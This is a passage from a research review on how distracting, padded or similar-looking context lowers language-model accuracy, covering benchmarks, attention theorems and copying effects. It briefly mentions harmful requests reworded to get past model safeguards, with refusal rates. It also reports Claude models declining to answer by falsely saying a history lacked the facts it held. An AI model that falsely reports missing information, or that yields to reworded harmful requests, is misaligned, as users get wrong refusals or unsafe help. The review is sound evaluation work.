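These losses are more worrying because the scoring was lenient. Where a dataset had originally used plain accuracy, Lee and colleagues generally counted a question as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. In GSM-IC, the 2023 test with one added sentence, models solved almost every variant at least once in twenty attempts. The losses in NoisyBench remain large even with repeated attempts, which suggests that a hard negative often misleads a model on every attempt.

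The paper also claims that random text is enough to make models misaligned, but its table shows that the scores it cites came from tests with hard negatives, which are texts that Gemini wrote to make the questions harder. On the bias test BBQ, these texts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0, and with random chat history 84.0 and 85.0. Random text therefore lowered their scores by 4 to 10 points, compared with 34 and 59 for hard negatives.

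A separate test in the paper gives little support to the broader claim about safety. Lee and colleagues added random documents to harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 49.0%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82.3% to 75.9%.

The results are also harder to interpret because most of the distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, so a noisy condition differs from the clean one in both content and length. In a smaller experiment, the researchers mixed types of distractor while keeping the total length constant. Mixtures with hard negatives did more harm than the mixture without them, so length cannot explain the whole effect.

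The size of the effect also varies between studies. On MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 70.0 to 16.2 with NoisyBench's hard negatives. But *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found that the larger Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, did at least as well with 18 documents as with the evidence alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a non-reasoning model, fell from 40.5% to 23.3% in the same test. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so they don't show which difference mattered.

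Human checking of the added material may also affect how much accuracy falls. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with pictures. They added true but useless information to images such as charts, and human experts kept only the 506 images in which it was irrelevant and left the answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5, 6.3 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and between 8.1 and 12.8 for five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL. These losses are much smaller than most of those in NoisyBench, but a detail in a picture is also a much smaller addition than 12,000 tokens of text.

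### Longer reasoning and the use of tools

Lee and colleagues also tested how a distractor's similarity to the question affects a model's reasoning. They converted both into vectors and sorted the pairs into five groups by how closely the vectors matched. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning; if anything, the reasoning became slightly shorter. The researchers conclude that a model uses the extra tokens to check a distractor that looks useful.

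That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity. The five groups contained all three types of distractor, and the most similar pairs were probably mostly hard negatives. In several datasets, Gemini wrote the hard negatives to be confusing, so they may have led to longer reasoning for reasons other than their resemblance to the question. A cleaner test would vary only the similarity of one type of distractor.

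The experiment with tools is more directly relevant to agents. Lee and colleagues gave the reasoning models a workflow in which they could plan over several steps and call tools such as a search program and a calculator. The workflow did better than the model alone when the input was clean, but worse in all three noisy conditions.

The researchers suggest that the workflow encourages a model to trust whatever its tools return, that mistakes carry over from one step to the next, and that misleading context leads to more searches, which bring in more irrelevant text. They did not test these explanations separately, and they used only one software library for building agents. Still, the reversal shows that a workflow chosen for its results on clean benchmarks can be the worse choice in practice.

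### Which kinds of resemblance do harm

Finding out what makes a lookalike harmful requires changing the type of resemblance while keeping the length fixed. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, as part of testing a theorem about attention. They gave models 300 short records, about 20,000 tokens in total, and asked about a character from popular fiction. The model had to give the answer and the number of the one record that contained it. For the question "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?", the other 299 records took one of four forms.

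| Other records | Example | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Catalogue notes about objects | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world | Facts about battles and family lines | 100% | 100% |
| Same format | The castles of clearly different characters | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Same format and surname | The castles of Robert and Renly Baratheon | 100% | 98.3% |

Irrelevant text lowered accuracy when it shared the evidence's format, but not when it shared its topic. Surprisingly, text that shared both the format and a surname seemed to do less harm than text that shared only the format. Ghaffari and colleagues conclude that similar structure is more damaging than similar names.

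The evidence for this is thin. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, mainly because of rate limits and timeouts, leaving 36 valid answers in the same-format condition, of which four were wrong. GPT-4.1 made two errors in 60 answers with the same format and one when the surnames matched as well. Only Claude's drop in accuracy from 100% to 88.9% was statistically significant, and the researchers did not directly test the difference between the same-format and matching-surname conditions. They also never tested similar names by themselves, because the records with matching surnames used the same format too. The results suggest that a shared format can cause errors when length is held fixed, but not that similar names are safer.

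Ghaffari and colleagues report a far larger effect from a second experiment, in which Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had to find a secret code. The context always contained the sentence that stated the code and fifty others. Most of the others were generic filler, but in some trials they included decoys, which repeated the true sentence with only the number changed. The model was right in all 15 trials without decoys. Its accuracy fell to 67% with one decoy and 33% with two.

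It is doubtful that this question still has a unique answer. If one sentence gives the code as 4821 and an otherwise identical one gives it as 7390, even an ideal reader can only guess. With $k$ decoys, a reader who picks one of the codes at random is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
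| Random guessing | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Gemma's results are close to guessing throughout, and with 15 trials per point the differences could easily be chance. By the definition used here, these decoys are contradictions, not irrelevant text, because they change what an ideal reader should believe. The steep fall therefore shows how quickly conflicting answers make a question unanswerable, not that the model failed to ignore text it should have ignored.

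A variation on the experiment supports this reading. The other sentences had the same kind of code but a different label, such as "backup code". These were true lookalikes, because a careful reader could tell them apart from the evidence. The model was right every time, even with a hundred of them.

Real passages provide a fairer test. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage that held the answer and many that did not. They kept the length fixed and gradually replaced neutral filler or random Wikipedia passages with related ones from a search program. Another model had checked that none of the related passages contained the answer, even in different words. Some could still support a rival answer, but those should be much rarer than in the decoy experiment.

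As related passages replaced the filler, accuracy fell steeply at first and then levelled off. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one dataset at the full length, replacing the first 10% of the filler caused 58% of the total loss. If each related passage had done equal harm, that share would have been 10%. The pattern was common across models and datasets, though not universal.

The "single drop of ink" in the paper's title is about a hundred passages, since each was 100 to 150 tokens long and together they filled 10% of a 128,000-token context. In the experiment, the first hundred lookalikes did much more damage than the next hundred. The best estimate of the harm from a single one is still Amiraz and colleagues' range of about 6 to 11 points, which applies to highly distracting passages and to open models from 2024.

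## Length as a separate cause of error

Gao and colleagues changed the contents of the context but kept its length fixed. In ordinary use, a search that returns ten more documents adds content, lengthens the input, and often puts more text between the evidence and the question. Any of these changes could lower accuracy.

### How to separate length from content

To separate length from content, an experiment needs three versions of each question. One contains only the evidence, another adds neutral filler, and a third adds ordinary irrelevant text of the same length as the filler. The total loss of accuracy $A$ then splits into two parts:

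$$A_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{ordinary}} = (A_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{neutral}}) + (A_{\text{neutral}} - A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of content. If a model scores 90% on the short version, 84% with neutral filler and 60% with ordinary text, length accounts for 6 of the 30 points lost. This only works if the filler is neutral, because any harm it does other than by adding length is also counted in the first bracket.

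Experiments on length also need to control for the position of the evidence. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used 3,200 test items that combined four context lengths, ten evidence positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning. For three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, the benefit of the evidence fell sharply as the context grew, and also depended on the evidence's position.

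Shortening a context has its own confound, because cutting part of a long document may remove evidence along with the distractors. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) notes that accuracy can then fall even when removing only the distractors would have raised it.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models did best when the evidence was near the start or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *MUDDLE*. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), by Levy and colleagues, found that padding the input could lower accuracy on reasoning problems even in short contexts.

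### Thirty thousand tokens of padding

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to eliminate the other explanations one at a time. They split each problem into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. In a fourth task, which they created, the model read the values of 50 variables and added three of them. The evidence was always in one piece at the start, where it should be easy to find.

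The researchers first used essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham as padding. With 30,000 tokens of essays, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. In a separate run, the researchers asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. It did so perfectly for 97% of the problems, the same share as without the padding. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can retrieve all the information it needs and still answer less accurately.

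This result is less conclusive than "perfect retrieval" suggests. The copying test shows that the model could find the evidence when told to, but it may not have used that evidence properly in the run where it had to solve the problem. Retrieval was also worse on other tasks. The losses of 13.9% to 85% reported in the paper's abstract are percentage points. Llama had the 85-point loss on the sums, where its share of perfect copies also fell by 17 points. The range doesn't cover every result, since Llama lost only 12.3 points on GSM8K at the full length.

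Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with whitespace, which they expected to be the least distracting text possible. In one example problem, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

For the two open models, the researchers also masked the padding, so that the models gave it no attention. In another test, they placed the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

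| Task | Accuracy without padding | Essays in between | Whitespace in between | Masked padding in between | Whitespace before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| HumanEval | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |

Putting the evidence next to the question cut the accuracy loss caused by whitespace from 48 points to 20 on the sums, but made almost no difference on MMLU. The distance between evidence and question therefore can't explain the loss on MMLU.

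Du and colleagues also tested three stronger, closed models, with only whitespace as filler, and two of them lost much less accuracy. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o still got every sum right and lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The third, a Claude Sonnet model, fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to pick an option. The large losses reported in the paper's abstract therefore come mostly from two small open models.

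### What masking rules out

A model can't attend to masked padding, so the padding can't draw attention away from the evidence or mislead the model with its content. If adding masked padding still lowers accuracy, something other than distraction must be causing the drop.

But the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers, which the model uses to compute how far apart they are. If the evidence takes up positions 1 to 100 and the question starts at position 30,101, masking leaves a gap of 30,000 positions. The model never encounters a gap like this in training, so the drop in accuracy may come from the gap rather than from length. Du and colleagues also suspect that the cause lies in which positions a model is trained on.

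Liu tested this by having Qwen 2.5 1.5B find a secret code in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, which was either masked or left visible. The model was right 96% to 99% of the time with visible filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time with masked filler. If masking measured how much length lowers accuracy, the visible filler should have lowered it at least as much.

Whitespace turned out to be a poor baseline too. Liu gave the same model MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of different kinds of padding:

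| Padding | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Du and colleagues chose blank space as the least distracting padding, but it lowered accuracy by far the most. Long runs of blank space are presumably rare in training data, which may be why the model handles them badly. Both of the paper's tests for pure length used unusual inputs, so they probably overstate how much the same amount of ordinary text would lower accuracy.

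But Liu's results do not show that length is harmless in general. Finding the code is very easy because the question repeats the wording of the evidence. The models in the retrieval tests had at most three billion parameters, and on MMLU Liu tried visible neutral text only up to about 4,000 tokens. We would need to see MMLU results with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text, and neither paper includes that test.

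Liu also argues that competing text is the main cause of errors. When statements about other secret codes replaced the neutral filler, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. But every context that long also contained at least one statement that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%. The drop therefore came mainly from contradictions rather than irrelevant text.

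Gao and colleagues studied a more realistic setting and found that length had a larger effect. When they filtered the passages in a long context, most of the improvement came from shortening the context. Removing related passages helped substantially only when almost none were left. This fits their earlier result that the first related passages do most of the harm, since a filter that removes half of them still leaves enough to do most of that harm.

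### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma ran the best-known tests of long inputs, on 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company sells search software, so it benefits if people believe that models handle long contexts badly, but it published its code, which lets others check the results.

The main experiment hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question about it, such as what writing advice the author got from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight versions of the hidden sentence, some closer to the wording of the question than others. With short inputs, the stronger models did well on all eight. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the sentences that resembled the question less. This helps explain why the models Liu tested handled long inputs well, since the evidence in those tests matched the question almost word for word.

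Chroma kept the question and the hidden sentence the same and added text around them, so the task itself didn't get harder. However, the added text came from real essays and research papers, some on the same subject as the question, so longer inputs also contained more passages that could look relevant.

Length can't be the whole explanation. When Chroma shuffled the sentences around the hidden sentence, all 18 models did better on average. Chroma had expected the hidden sentence to become harder to spot, because it would no longer interrupt a coherent passage. Both versions had the same length and sentences, so the difference must come from how the text was organized. Chroma does not know why coherent text is harder.

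The company also tested models on 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or just the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. This comparison is close to the choice a developer faces, but it can't isolate the effect of length, because the full history also contains distractors and makes the model search for the evidence.

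In the last test, models had to copy a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. All of them did worse on longer sequences. But the task itself is harder at 10,000 words than at 25, because the model has to keep track of how many words it has written.

### Where the evidence is

Position affects accuracy less consistently than the title *Lost in the Middle* suggests. Chroma tried eleven positions for the hidden sentence and found no notable difference in accuracy. But in the copying test, models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. Kukreja and colleagues moved the irrelevant text instead of the evidence, and it suppressed the correct answer about equally wherever they put it. They used at most 300 tokens of irrelevant text, and the suppression levelled off by about 50 tokens.

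The position of the question can also matter. When Lee and colleagues put an unrelated chat history after the question, the model tended to answer the last message in the history. They recommend putting the question at the end, after any retrieved text. That is easy with a single question, but an agent's original task usually stays near the start of the context while tool results accumulate after it.

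### Long contexts in 2026

The best models now handle much longer contexts than the ones Du and colleagues tested. In MRCR, a common benchmark, the model reads a long conversation containing several very similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives scores for the version of MRCR with eight such requests.

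| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points between the two ranges, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, lost fewer than four. The similar requests in this task are easy to mistake for the right one, so GPT-6 Astra handles both long contexts and close distractors on this task.

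Models still lose more accuracy when they have to follow a long chain of connections. The GraphWalks benchmark gives a model a long list of links between points, and one version asks it to start at one point and work outwards through the links. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's system card for its mid-2026 models reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Chroma notes that a larger input also means a larger graph to search, so these scores don't separate the effect of length from the effect of a harder task.

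In another part of GraphWalks, the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given point. On this easier task, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at one million tokens. The model can clearly find what it needs in a context of that size, and most of its errors in the harder version probably come from having to combine many findings. But neither benchmark adds neutral text to an otherwise unchanged problem, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the effect of length alone remains.

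### Why the effect differs by task

*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared two kinds of question at the same context lengths. SQuAD questions can be answered from a single passage, while HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one. As the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on SQuAD and from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA.

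They suggest a simple model of why this happens. If attention were spread evenly over the context, evidence of $|s|$ tokens in a context of $L$ tokens would get a share of $|s|/L$, and the chance of using $k$ pieces of evidence correctly would be proportional to

$$\left(\frac{|s|}{L}\right)^k$$

This predicts far too large a loss. The share falls to one eighth at 2,048 tokens, so accuracy on SQuAD, where $k$ is 1, should have dropped from 63.5% to about 8%. It dropped only to 57.0%, because text that matches the question gets much more than an even share of attention.

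Multiplying losses still helps estimate how much of the drop on HotpotQA comes from needing two facts. GPT-4.1 kept about 90% of its original accuracy on SQuAD. If it had the same 90% chance of using each of the two facts in a HotpotQA question correctly in the longer context, it would keep 81% of its accuracy there and score about 46%. But it scored 30.5%, so needing two facts explains only about 11 of the 27 points lost.

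Part of the remainder may come from how Dhara and Sheth built the contexts. They kept a stretch of up to 256 tokens that contained the answer, but the other facts needed for a HotpotQA question could lie outside it. A model that has to guess a missing fact is probably easier to mislead. The padding also came from other questions in the same dataset, so the experiment measures the effect of the padding's content as well as its length.

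When a model looks up a single, clearly worded fact, length causes almost none of the loss in accuracy. Even a model with 1.5 billion parameters could find such a fact in 32,000 tokens of neutral text, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors among 20,000 tokens of unrelated records in Ghaffari and colleagues' test. Length probably matters more when the evidence is worded differently from the question or when a model has to combine several facts, but no experiment here gives a reliable figure for its share of the loss. There may be no single figure, because the loss caused by content depends on length. In Chroma's tests, the same distractors did more harm in longer inputs.

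## How irrelevant text changes the model's computation

Researchers have studied the calculations inside models and found two processes that could explain how irrelevant text causes errors. Irrelevant text can take the model's attention away from the evidence, and the model can copy words from the irrelevant text into its answer.

### Competition for attention

Ghaffari and colleagues proved a theorem about competition for attention. It covers a single attention calculation, in which one piece of evidence competes with $N$ distractors, and it puts an upper limit on the model's accuracy. The theorem uses these quantities:

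- $S$ is the attention score of the evidence, which is never higher than $\gamma$.
- $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are the scores of the distractors. Each is an independent random draw from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, which divides every score before the softmax. A lower temperature gives more of the weight to the highest scores.
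- $\rho$ is the share of attention that the evidence needs in order to be useful.
- $a_0$ is the base accuracy, the most the model can achieve when the evidence gets less than that share, for example by guessing.

With the temperature added, the softmax formula gives the evidence the share

$$w_E = \frac{e^{S/\tau}}{e^{S/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{Z_i/\tau}}$$

and the theorem says that the accuracy $A_N$ obeys

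$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$.

The proof uses only the highest-scoring distractor. If that distractor scores at least $b$, its weight is at least $(1-\rho)/\rho$ times that of the evidence, so the evidence gets at most a share $\rho$ of the attention, even if we ignore the other distractors. When $\rho = 1/2$, for example, a distractor with the same score as the evidence leaves the evidence at most half of the attention.

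The evidence can therefore get more than $\rho$ only if every distractor scores below $b$. Each distractor does so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, and the scores are independent, so all $N$ do so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. Accuracy is at most 1 in those cases and at most $a_0$ otherwise, which gives the limit.

If the evidence score is 3, the standard deviation is 1, the threshold is one half and the base accuracy is zero, then the logarithm is zero and $b$ is 3. Each distractor has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching $b$, so the limit on accuracy is 0.987 with 10 distractors, 0.874 with 100 and 0.259 with 1,000. With enough distractors, at least one will almost certainly beat any fixed evidence score. To keep the limit at a chosen level, the evidence score has to grow roughly like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

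That growth is slow, but the theorem leaves out the combined weight of the other distractors. Ghaffari and colleagues mention this as a second cause of failure, called softmax dilution. In the example, with a temperature of 1, the evidence has a weight of $e^3$, or about 20, and a distractor has an average weight of $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65, so twelve average distractors together have about the same weight as the evidence. With 100 distractors, the evidence gets only about 11% of the attention. Under the theorem's assumptions, accuracy would then be close to zero, far below the limit of 87%.

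| Distractors | Limit on accuracy with an evidence score of 3 | Score needed for a limit of 90% | Score needed to get half of the attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 87.4% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 25.9% | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 5.2 | 14.3 |

The last column is the sum of the average weights of all the distractors, and it grows like $\ln N$. The square root is therefore only a minimum requirement, and in this example it is far from enough.

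Dilution does not depend on the bell curve. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if all the scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, no single token among $n$ can get a share larger than

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\tau}$$

This happens because the largest possible weight is only $e^{\delta/\tau}$ times the smallest, and the denominator contains $n$ weights. They also showed that the scores in a standard language model always have such a range, so every attention head must spread its attention thinly once $n$ is large enough.

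How soon this happens depends on the head. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of program code, the range averaged 5.7 across heads but reached 14.8 in one. At a temperature of 1, a head with the average range can give at most about 7% of its attention to any one of those tokens. A head with a range of 14.8 could still give about 99% of its attention to a single token among 32,000. This may be why even small models can find a secret code in that much neutral filler.

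Gao and colleagues tried to fix this by lowering the attention temperature, which gives more weight to the highest scores. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained at a temperature of 1, and its accuracy fell whatever share of the context consisted of related passages. Veličković and colleagues point out that sharper attention also makes errors worse when the wrong token has the highest score.

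No single rule determines how much sharper attention needs to be in longer contexts. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a growth rate of $\sqrt{\log n}$ for scores that follow a bell curve, but $\log n$ for scores from a geometric model. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the rate depends on how many scores lie close to the highest one, and that proposed rates go up to $(\log n)^2$. The square root in Ghaffari and colleagues' theorem therefore comes from their assumption of a bell curve.

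They tested that assumption by hiding a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 filler sentences and measuring how much attention Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B gave to each sentence. The logarithms of these amounts did not follow a bell curve in Gemma, and with 100 sentences they were not independent in either model. Attention also depended on a sentence's position, regardless of its content.

The highest scores in Llama 3 were more extreme than the theorem assumes. For 100 scores, the highest averaged 2.96 standard deviations, compared with about 2.5 for the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve. Ghaffari and colleagues still consider the theorem a useful guide, because Llama's highest scores were on average 93% to 97% of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This is weaker support than it seems, because the formula is accurate only for very large $N$. For 100 draws, it gives 3.0 instead of 2.5.

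The more serious problem for the theorem is that Gemma found the code every time with up to 400 filler sentences. Its accuracy fell only when other sentences gave a different code in the same words. Ghaffari and colleagues therefore interpret $N$ as the number of distractors whose scores are close to that of the evidence, which may be far smaller than the number of sentences. This interpretation makes sense and fits the finding that lookalikes do more harm than neutral text. But they did not measure that number, so the theorem can't yet predict how much a given text will lower a model's accuracy.

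### Copying from the context

After its last layer, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a second softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token's logit rises simply because the token has appeared earlier in the context. They call this contextual entrainment and measure it for a token $t$ as

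$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context and question}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{question})$$

Researchers gave models the prompt "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", preceded by a sentence such as "On the inside, bananas are white" or "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", or by the single word "Promotion". In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, each addition raised the logit of a word it contained, such as "white", "Ottawa" or "Promotion". Such tokens usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the added text made them 10 to 100 times as likely. Random words also had this effect, so it can't depend entirely on meaning. But meaning does affect its size, since false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

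Entrainment does not require earlier words to repeat, unlike induction, a simpler form of copying that researchers already knew about. In induction, if a text contains "Category 40 ids node struction" and later "Category 40 ids node", the model predicts "struction" because the words before it have come up again.

The effect on the correct answer was less consistent. Irrelevant and random text slightly lowered the correct answer's logit in every model except the one trained to follow instructions. Related text sometimes helped. For example, Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but "Spanish" became the more likely continuation when the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia.

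Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They trained an on/off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B to find a small set that, when turned off, raised the correct token as much as possible relative to the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. In one test, the model read "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then had to name the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" was its second most likely token and "Moscow" its fourth. With the 36 heads off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

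Turning off these heads had little effect on the model's other abilities, but each question type needed a different set of 30 to 110 heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searching over several question types at once gives a set that reduces entrainment and preserves ordinary recall better than one tuned to a single type.

Entrainment does not necessarily cause wrong answers. On the test questions about capitals, the distracting text raised the distracting token from an average rank of 1,757 to 38, but the correct token's average rank stayed at 1.00. Entrainment matters more when the model is less sure of the answer. It could help explain why models put a stray number into a calculation, as when GPT-3 subtracted the rent that Lucy's mother pays from Lucy's savings. It can't directly explain the $96 for Maria's soap, because the model did not use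 the number in the added sentence.

### Copying in larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the power law

$$E(M) = a \cdot M^{b}$$

where $E$ is the rise in the distracting token's logit and $M$ is the number of parameters. If $b$ is negative, larger models copy less.

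| Added text | Rise in the smallest model | Rise in the largest model | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

Larger models copied less from false and related statements but more from irrelevant and random text. The Pythia models, from another developer, showed the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at both copying and filtering out unsuitable content, but that the filtering only works on text with some bearing on the question. They did not look inside the models, so this explanation is a guess.

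They conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. But in their data, larger models are not more likely to prefer the distracting token. With irrelevant text in the context, the correct token's average lead over the distracting one grew from 3.3 in the smallest model to 6.0 in the largest, because larger models have learned the answers better. This raises the odds in favour of the correct token from about 28 to 1 to almost 400 to 1. Copying from irrelevant text also stopped increasing at around 2.7 billion parameters, so we shouldn't extend the trend to today's much larger models.

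### Why the correct answer loses support

Copying can make a wrong token more likely, but it doesn't explain why the correct token's logit would fall. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause. The table shows how different texts changed the logit of "Berlin" when they came before "The capital of Germany is". The last column converts each change into odds, assuming all other logits stay the same.

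| Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | 122 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | 6 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | 0.07 |

In this example, a sentence about computer simulations lowered support for "Berlin" almost as much as a false statement about the capital did.

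The effect is less uniform across many questions. A short irrelevant fact lowered the correct token's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 on average in four models, but raised it by 0.5 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An irrelevant paragraph lowered it in all five. In Pythia 6.9B, the short fact lowered the logit by 0.5, whereas the study of model sizes found that it rose by 0.4. The choice of distractors may explain part of this difference, because the intrusion study by default used the most damaging sentence for each question. Sentences chosen in other ways did less damage but produced the same pattern inside the model.

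A model keeps an internal state for each token, which is a long list of numbers. Each attention head reads from the states of earlier tokens and adds to the current token's state. The state at the last position determines the next token.

The researchers first ruled out two simple explanations: that the model had lost its information about Germany, and that it had treated the sentence about computers as an answer. The information associated with Germany was practically unchanged at that word. The attention heads that pick out answers of the right kind placed about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% on a correct answer in a matching sentence.

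They then replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers with those from a run without the irrelevant text. In four of the five models, this restored 41% to 90% of the correct token's lost support. But when the context contained the answer, the same replacement removed 45% to 87% of the context's benefit, so the researchers needed a more selective target.

They gave each head $h$ a score, averaged over $n$ examples:

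$$s_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{h,j}\,\max\!\left(0,\; c^{\text{clean}}_{h,j} - c^{\text{irrelevant}}_{h,j}\right)$$

Here $a_{h,j}$ is the share of attention that the head gives to the irrelevant text in example $j$, and $c_{h,j}$ is the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, measured without or with that text. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the irrelevant text, and adding that text lowers its contribution from 0.8 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.15 on that example. Kukreja and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

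Because the score selects heads whose support for the correct answer falls, only the source of that fall is a new finding. A head's output is the sum of contributions from each part of the context, so the researchers could separate the irrelevant text's contribution from that of everything else, which is mainly the question. The table shows the results for twenty intrusion heads in each model, with a short irrelevant text.

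| Model | Change in support for the correct token | From the irrelevant text | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −2.91 |

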